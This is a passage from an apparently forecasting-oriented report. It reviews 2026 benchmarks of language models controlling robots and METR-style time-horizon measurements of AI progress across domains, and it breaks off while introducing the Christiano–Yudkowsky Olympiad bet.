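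The model can also choose every movement itself. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested this method on a pair of real robot arms:

1. The model receives an instruction, pictures from three cameras and the current position of the arms.
2. It calls a movement tool and gives seven numbers for each arm. Three set the gripper's position, three set its orientation and one sets how wide it opens.
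3. Ordinary geometry software works out which joint angles will put the gripper there, and a safety check limits how far the arm can move at once.
4. The arms move, and the model receives new pictures.
5. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished, gives up, breaks something or uses up its 40 actions.

A model that works as a coding agent can instead write a program that sends many such commands, run it, and rewrite it if the result is bad.

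A vision-language-action model, by contrast, learns movement from robot data. Typically, somebody steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers train the model to do the same, as the roboticist Benjie Holson describes in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The model turns pictures and an instruction into a rapid stream of movements without stopping to reason in words. Other developers start from video generators or from huge simulations of many kinds of robot.

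Success by each kind of system is evidence for a different conclusion. If a language model with no robot practice loads a dishwasher, the skill must have transferred from text, code and pictures. If a vision-language-action model does it, a forecaster learns that training on robot data works, but very little about whether progress in mathematics or software will speed up physical work. When a language model plans and a trained controller moves the robot, both contribute to the success.

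*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets two rules for fairly testing a language model as a robot's policy, the system that chooses its next movement. No trained controller may stand between the model and the robot, and the testers may not give the model any extra robot training. These rules can't exclude robot training that the model's developer did earlier and never announced.

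### Whole jobs and single steps

Robots' Last Exam tests whether a model can finish an entire job. Its first results, for nine models, came out on 28 November 2026. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*, a Vietnamese news report, the jobs come from O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations, and take place in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. A robot might have to fetch the right utensils, operate a machine and serve a drink. An early mistake may make later steps impossible.

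Each model attempted 16 of these workflows in two ways. In Agent Mode, it controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 finished two, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the November version of OpenAI's model, finished one. In Embodied Mode, the models had to use a simulated Astribot S1, a robot whose two arms have limited reach and range of motion. None of the nine models finished a workflow in this mode.

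The workflows were equally hard to plan in both modes, so most of Fable's drop from five to none probably comes from having to move a whole arm. A floating gripper can approach a cup from any side, but an arm also needs room for its elbow and shoulder. A model with some ability can still score zero, since one with a 17% chance of finishing each workflow would fail all 16 about one time in 20. But bad luck is a much less likely explanation when nine models all score zero.

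The makers also split the work into 80 separate tasks and prepared the right starting conditions for each. Fable finished 46 of them, or 57.5%. At that rate, a model will rarely complete a long job that requires many such tasks.

NVIDIA and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, measured the effect of length more directly with LADDER, a test that chains simple actions together. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best language models succeeded about a third of the time on tasks of eight to ten actions. If a task had nine actions, each equally likely to succeed, that rate would mean about 89% success per action. At 99% per action, the model would finish 91% of the tasks. A score like the zero in Embodied Mode could therefore rise very quickly, as Carl Shulman's point about reliability implies.

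### Finding the way and grasping

Three days before those results, the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. According to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details such as the melody it had to play. Full success scored 100, and partial progress scored between 0 and 100.

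GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average score of 71.0, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the other ten of its 71 points came from partial credit. Scores varied very widely between tasks.

| Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal | Arriving without moving any packages | Every model, every attempt |
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | Most models, in most attempts |
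| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten attempts |
| Conveyor | A part sits fully in place on a cart | GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten attempts |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack | Five of 90 attempts by nine models |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got even one piece in |

Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the perfect walking scores mainly show that the models could find a route. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own robot experiments, in which its models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

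In late 2025, Andon Labs gave language models control of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help pass the butter in an office. The robot accepted simple commands such as "rotate" and "go to these coordinates". The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%, according to Jacobs in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*.

In AA-Robotics-Sim, the models struggled most with using the robot's hands. Laurente-Ticong reports that every model that got a box onto a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers, a method that doesn't work for a sock. In a separate trial, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. Astra's perfect record on the conveyor shows that models can sometimes place a part accurately, so these failures don't mean that models are generally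 unable to use hands.

### Knowledge against precision

RoboDojo allows a direct comparison between language models and models that developers have trained on robot data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms and 18 tasks for real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five categories:

- **Generalization**, doing a familiar job in changed lighting or among as many as 25 distracting objects
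- **Memory**, such as remembering an object that has gone past on a conveyor and picking out a matching one later
- **Precision**, such as inserting tubes into a rack
- **Long-horizon**, with many steps in a row
- **Open**, following instructions that can refer to almost anything

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each simulated task, 2,100 in total. It succeeded in 22.5% of them and ranked first, ahead of 40 trained robot models. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the trained models.

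| Category | GPT-6 Astra (%) | DM0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long-horizon | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Astra did best on tasks that needed knowledge. It arranged number tiles into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained model reached 5%. It never inserted the tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts, and it built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best trained model. In one tile game, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play but failed all 50 attempts at the task, while the best trained model succeeded in 90%.

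Its first place therefore depended on the mix of tasks, as Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* argues. If RoboDojo had left out the Open category, DM0.5 would have led 23.7% to 20.4%. Unlike the trained models, the language models also received a written description of each task and how its stages would be scored.

### What went wrong

#### Planning, perception and grasping

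Failures like these could come from planning, perception, grasping, speed or the software between the model and the robot. To find out which, Leet and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks with real robot arms, 20 times per task. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, scored each attempt from video based on how far it got. The best models averaged between 45% and 48%, mostly from partly completed tasks.

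The models could generally work out what to do next and how to recover from a failed action, so poor planning seldom caused failures. They usually failed because they ran out of actions or made a mistake that they couldn't undo. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved side of a pen lid and shot it out of reach. Other models knocked objects off the table or bumped a safe shut before they had filled it.

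Many of the wasted actions involved grasping. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the weaker models, closed its gripper on nothing 64% of the time, compared with 32–39% for several of the stronger ones. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time but needed an average of 6.7 actions to get its gripper into position, a sixth of the actions it was allowed.

Stacking bowls shows how closely perception and grasping are connected. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the models had to pinch the thin wall. A gripper holding the wall gave almost the same reading as an empty one, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The five stronger models did this consistently and completed the task in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding, and none completed more than 25%. Sagging arms and misleading camera angles caused trouble for every model,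 but the stronger models detected and corrected the resulting errors, and general reasoning seems to have helped them do so.

The test setup can also cause failures. The bottles the models had to stand upright were so far away that the arms were almost fully stretched, and the software limited how much the grippers could tilt. In 180 attempts, the models stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two.

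#### Speed

Current language models think for several seconds between movements, which works for handling a bowl on a table but not for anything that moves. In RoboDojo, Astra missed a moving object on a conveyor. When Anthropic tested Claude with a robot dog, Claude could get the dog behind a beach ball but couldn't push the ball back in a controlled way. People could do this after some practice because they saw the ball drift and adjusted immediately.

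#### Control software

Robocurve, the non-profit organisation behind Leet and colleagues' study, showed that a model's performance depends heavily on how it is connected to the robot. It asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms, first through the original controls and then through new tools that Robocurve had developed with Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The new tools let Astra change the speed of the arms and send several commands without reasoning again between them. Astra and the number of times it could respond stayed the same. Laurente-Ticong gives the results.

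| Measure | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time to finish | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of AI processing per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference, a split as uneven as five against ten would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The changes in time and cost are even more striking. Part of what looked like a lack of physical skill was time spent waiting. Forecasters should therefore expect some sudden improvements in robotics that need no new model, and should not treat a low score as a fixed limit on a model's ability.

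But better software can't make up for a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues connected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the robot in the same way, and GPT-5.5 finished 0.9% of the tasks while Astra finished 22.5%.

Astra's main weakness seems to be in the movements themselves, since it does better when a trained robot model supplies most of them. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares Astra alone with a hybrid of Astra and π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The hybrid scored 62.6 out of 100, and Astra alone scored 37.8. In the hybrid, π0.5 chose about 86% of the movement steps, and Astra chose or corrected the rest. However, adding π0.5 lowered the score for sorting objects according to a spoken-style instruction from 60 to 38.

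### Whether the skill carried over

Astra's results look like strong evidence of transfer because OpenAI promoted the model mainly for computer use. Playground, a company that ranks robot models, looked for the source of the skill by comparing 21 language models' robot ratings with their coding scores, and found a rank correlation of 0.81 (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Transfer from coding would produce this correlation, but so would a general increase in computing power, as it does with other benchmarks.

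The newest models no longer fit the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of beating a given rival on the same test by ten, so Astra's odds are about nine times higher than predicted. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction hardly changes the gap. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also improved greatly at coding, but its robot rating is close to the prediction.

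Playground believes that some companies have begun training their models specifically to use robots, although it admits that public results can't settle this. If it is right, the fastest recent progress came from that training rather than from transfer from abstract reasoning. Companies could still make models much better at physical work by training them for it, but mathematical breakthroughs would not be a sign that such progress was coming.

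In a smaller experiment, too, most of the improvement was on the training tasks. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), researchers trained a reasoning model on two RoboDojo tasks and tested it on all 42. Before the training, it succeeded in one of 540 attempts. Afterwards it succeeded in 21, of which 15 were on the two training tasks and six were on two others. It failed every attempt at the remaining 38 tasks, in large part because they were long. The six successes on other tasks are some evidence of transfer, but a model that succeeds this rarely would be of little use for housework.

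### Specialised models and machines at work

Specialised robot models have produced better results in real homes, though not on every kind of task. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its machines in 30 unfamiliar homes. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version without earlier training on Figure's data about human behaviour completed 9%.

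This fits what Epoch AI reported about robotics in February 2026. In the last decade, developers of language models found that adapting a broadly trained model to a task works better than training one from scratch, and Epoch sees early evidence that the same is becoming true in robotics. So robotics benefits from transfer, but the clearest gains come from data about physical behaviour.

In the LADDER test, a leading specialised model could move a single object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row. Language models were much better at these longer sequences.

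Deployed machines are more reliable mainly because their work is more predictable. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra barriers around the robot, and the parts were the same kind every day. The world's factories had five million industrial robots in 2025, but very few were humanoids or used the latest AI.

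Language models are nowhere near that speed or cost. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best model finishes about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in AI processing. No factory would pay this to move a sheet of metal, but a laboratory might for a rare procedure that nobody has time to program. Language models could therefore become useful for unusual jobs well before they compete on routine ones.

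### Why progress might be slow or fast

Reporters from the newsletter ChinaTalk visited the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026 and wrote *Robots Still Suck*. They found real gains since the previous year but thought only an expert would notice them. A roboticist had told them a year earlier that solving the robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to having any real effect on the world. That estimate supports Timothy B. Lee in his argument with Ajeya Cotra, who thinks brains are the main problem.

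The usual explanation for slow progress is a lack of data. Text is free on the internet, but someone has to produce robot data. Maniformer, a Chinese company, pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its grippers, and has collected more than a million hours of real-world data. At that rate, a million hours would cost about $12 million in wages, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The amount of data may therefore be a smaller obstacle than it was, although nobody knows how many hours are enough.

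Hands are a harder problem. The best ones on sale in Austin cost $50,000 each, and they also wear out or overheat. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the finger motors overheated during long use in HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra directs a humanoid robot around a kitchen.

Laundry combines most of the problems. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, Fung explains that when a robot picks up one corner of a T-shirt, the rest changes shape. People feel the fabric slipping and tighten their grip without thinking, while many robots have to rely on cameras. A robot that has learned to fold shirts can't simply pass the skill on to one with different fingers, joints and balance. Physical skills may therefore need fresh practice for each type of body, whereas software improvements spread to every copy at once. Yet a humanoid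 robot has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, so abilities are uneven within robotics too.

Touch may matter less than experts thought. Holson had set household challenges for robots and expected some, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after developers gave them more demonstrations. Holson had also been fairly doubtful about language models in robotics.

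The recent measurements are the best argument for fast progress. By Playground's index, the leading model's odds of beating π0, the best model of October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, and then the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months. Leet and colleagues found that the best score on their six tasks doubled every 54 days between July and October. But a score of 48% can double only once more, and three or four months is a short period to project from.

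Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best language model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. Roboticists disagree about how far this approach can go. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly and is too big to run on a robot. Chong Zhang, at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model might eventually both reason and move well.

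### Laboratory work with human hands

An AI that cannot handle laboratory equipment might still tell an untrained person how to use it. If this works, the AI would need neither a robot nor an expert for the laboratory work that some routes to a decisive effect require.

Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025 and published the results as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It split 153 novices into two groups, one with access to language models and the internet and the other with access to only the internet. Both groups attempted the same series of hands-on biology tasks.

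In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

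That range includes a moderate disadvantage and a more than twofold benefit, so the trial cannot show that AI is useless to a novice, but it is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Written advice apparently did not make up for a lack of practice, even though language models already scored well on written biology tests. Today's models are much stronger, and only a new trial could show whether they help more.

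Robots that follow a language model's commands could let a malicious user make dangerous substances without a novice to do the physical work. Leet and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for tracking models' ability to control robots. For now, the result of zero in Embodied Mode and the rate of grasping failures suggest that an untrained person would still do the physical work better than a robot.

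### How to read a robot demonstration

Companies and researchers often present robots in short videos, which leave out much of what a forecaster needs to know. These checks catch the most common problems:

- **Find out who chose the movements.** In HomeBody, Astra picks from five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and other software moves the arm. The company 1X offers remote human supervision for difficult tasks with its home robot.
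- **Check the speed of the video.** HomeBody's makers play part of the drawer sequence at 14 times its real speed.
- **Count the attempts.** NVIDIA calculates that a robot which succeeds in 90% of 70 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. By the same method, Robocurve's ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.
- **Ask whether the setting was new.** Figure used 30 unfamiliar homes, while HomeBody's makers have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.
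- **Separate full successes from partial credit.** GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 71.0 in AA-Robotics-Sim came with 61 completed attempts out of 100.
- **Look at where the task started and ended.** Fable finished more than half of the single tasks in Robots' Last Exam when somebody had prepared the scene, but far fewer whole workflows.
- **Divide the total time and cost by the number of successes.** A robot that takes five minutes and fails four times out of five needs 25 minutes for each completed task.
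- **Ask what happened on real hardware.** Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real arms, and stopped after 33 recorded trials because its unsafe movements were damaging the equipment.

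## Measuring the rate of progress domain by domain

A test score shows how good a model is at one moment, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast each domain is improving. Percentage scores are an awkward measure of this because a rise from 20% to 40% may be a large advance on one test and a minor one on another, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

The most widely used unit for comparing domains is human time. In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. AI agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person does. The task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could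 each solve one.

### From task times to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets from a pile of tasks to a horizon:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.
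2. A model attempts every task six times. Staff check for cheating and count the successes.
3. A program fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR repeats this for each model, plots the horizons against release dates and fits a trend, which gives the doubling time.

With the correction for guessing that METR later added for multiple-choice tests, written in the form that is standard in test theory, the curve is:

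p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of guessing the right answer is c, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and zero for most software tasks.

On METR's own tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. For a model with a 100-minute horizon, a 400-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. If the model could also guess among four options, the chance would be 42%. For a model with a two-minute horizon, a 100-minute task is 5.6 doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance is about 3%.

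The same formula puts a model's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, or 20 minutes for the model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. It would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but nobody has a test good enough to check that. One of the original paper's lead authors, writing for METR, estimates that such a test would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

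Even when a model's average success rate is 50%, its reliability can also vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which tasks the model reliably completes could hand those over long before the average success rate looks good enough.

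### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's tasks are nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tests whether other domains followed the same trend by applying the method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores others had published.

Time horizons were similar across science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and more realistic software work, ranging from 50 minutes to more than 200 and doubling every two to six months.

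Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model uses web pages and desktop programs much as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter. But they were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. In OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, more than 75% of an earlier sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. Robots similarly fumble objects they have correctly identified. Inaccurate clicks may not fully explain the shorter horizons, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying code.

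Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR used drivers' reports of how far the car went before somebody had to take over. If a car needs help once every k minutes on average, and trouble is equally likely at any moment, its chance of driving t minutes without help is e^(−t/k). The horizon is the time at which this chance falls to 50%, which is about 0.69k, or 69 minutes for a car that needs help every 100 minutes. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, which would make its horizon look too long. Waymo's cars were probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need. The 20-month estimate therefore covers only Tesla's software and may be a poor guide to self-driving in general.

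METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but much of the data was rough. One researcher timed himself on 28 contest mathematics problems, and for competitive programming he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

Many benchmarks also publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to work out both the slope and the horizon. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. This shortcut can be very inaccurate for a model that scores very high or very low. Suppose a model gets 90% on tasks that all take 20 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is more than four hours, but if the true slope is 1.2, its horizon is only 71 minutes. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a steep slope, the shortcut overestimated the horizons of the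 best models.

### Software horizons in late 2026

Software horizons have grown much longer since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with 196 days (about 6.5 months) for the long-run trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

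The faster rate does not necessarily apply to other domains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and have trained models hardest. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models are improving too, but from a low level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

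Real work gives lower horizons as well. In Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*|

Six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. With METR's slope of 0.6, these gains correspond to a doubling of the horizon every three to four months, about the same as on METR's tests. But a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

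Part of that gap comes from whose time each organisation counts. METR's testers come to a task with no background, like new employees, while an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's testers 27 hours could then take an OpenAI researcher three, which would account for most of the difference.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a much less favourable comparison by requiring 80% success. It puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict. Unfamiliarity with the project can't explain a gap that large. A likelier reason is that short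 tasks in real work often fail for reasons unrelated to their length, which holds down the 80% horizon even while agents get better at long tasks. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

AI abilities are uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

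### A lag and a slower rate

Computer use and Tesla's driving software were both behind in 2025, but their rates of progress lead to very different forecasts. The horizon for computer use was much shorter than the horizon for software tasks but was growing about as fast, while driving was improving more slowly.

A horizon must double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to make up a 50-fold shortfall. The table shows how long a domain would take to reach the leading domain's current level.

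| Shortfall today | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 50-fold | 1.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 100-fold | 2.2 years | 11.1 years |

The rate of progress matters far more than the size of the shortfall. A domain 100 times behind needs only one more doubling than a domain 50 times behind, so misjudging the shortfall by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only four months at the faster rate.

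The leading domain will also have improved by then. If both horizons double every four months, the lagging one stays 50 times shorter and about two years behind. If one doubles every four months and the other every 20, the ratio between them grows about 4,000-fold in five years. But many uses of AI depend on a fixed level of skill. A model that can do an hour of office work on a computer is useful to an employer whether or not another model can do a year of mathematics.

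It takes comparable measurements from at least two dates to tell whether a domain is only behind or is also improving more slowly. Rates can also change. If a domain's time horizon is 50 times shorter than the leader's and doubles every 20 months for three years, then every four months, it reaches the leader's current level after about four years and three months instead of nine years. Robot control may have sped up in this way in the autumn of 2026, although the record is short. METR's 2025 study included hardly any domains with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. The study also had almost no data on the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

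### When length does not predict difficulty

A horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the model. METR checks this with the slope, β, and leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half the models. With a slope that low, doubling the length of a task changes the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

Questions about videos fail this test because accuracy falls only gently as the videos get longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would not be meaningfully comparable to 100 minutes of programming. To check whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding the real pattern, METR ran a model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which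 parts of each video matter. The length of those parts also made little or no difference. A question about a long video may need no more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip.

More surprisingly, although clients presumably pay more for freelance programming jobs that take longer, the price of a job in the SWE-Lancer benchmark did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. METR's researchers don't know why. When the length of tasks doesn't predict their difficulty, they recommend reporting the percentage of tasks completed instead of a time horizon.

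### Tests that models have nearly solved

The slope can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer, but the best models did about equally well regardless of length. Their curve was nearly flat, so METR could not reliably estimate where it would cross 50%. The mistakes that remain on a nearly solved test may come from faulty questions, which can be any length.

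METR's own tasks have had a similar problem. In April, Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, its results can rule out a short horizon but not a very long one. By August, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable on the tasks it then used, so the 27-hour estimate in the November update relies on new tasks.

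Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the successors of a model with a 27-hour horizon would outgrow such a test within a year.

### How much to trust the numbers

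Horizon estimates for individual models are very imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 20% difference between two models' horizons therefore means little.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long tasks take humans. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. No human successfully completed some of the tasks, so staff had to estimate those times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in task length could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction might be anywhere from 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts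 would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and recent progress would be faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

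Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

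This complicates comparisons between domains at different stages. If computer use follows the same pattern, a horizon of two minutes could grow very quickly at first, then more slowly once it passes half an hour. Fithian studied software tasks, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so any claim about exponential progress would depend partly on the chosen scale. A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by tracking a specific outcome, such as how often an AI completes a particular job and what each success costs.

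## Choosing the tasks a forecast rests on

Two forecasters can accept all the same measurements and still give dates 18 years apart, because each has to decide which tasks stand for AI progress as a whole. Suppose both want to know when AI will have a time horizon of one working month, or about 10,000 minutes. If h is the current horizon in minutes and d is the doubling time in months, the wait in years is:

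log₂(10,000 / h) × d / 12

The table applies this formula to two illustrative starting values. They are close to what METR found in July 2025 for contest mathematics and software (100 minutes) and for visual computer use (2 minutes).

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 11.1 years |
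| 2 minutes | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 20.5 years |

The longest wait is hypothetical, because nobody has measured a domain that combines the two-minute start with the 20-month doubling time, which comes from Tesla's driving software. Raising the target from a working month to a working year, which is 12 times as long, adds 3.6 doublings, or between 1.2 and 6 years.

The figures for late 2026 lead to different dates even within one domain. If METR's 27-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in less than ten months. OpenAI's estimates imply a horizon of about two hours for its own research tasks, which would take nearly two years to reach a working month at the same rate. Part of the difference is because OpenAI's experts work faster than METR's testers, but a forecaster still has to pick one starting point.

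### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event to which they would assign different odds because of their views of AI. Yudkowsky named several that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but none would resolve their disagreement soon. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students have nine hours to solve six problems.

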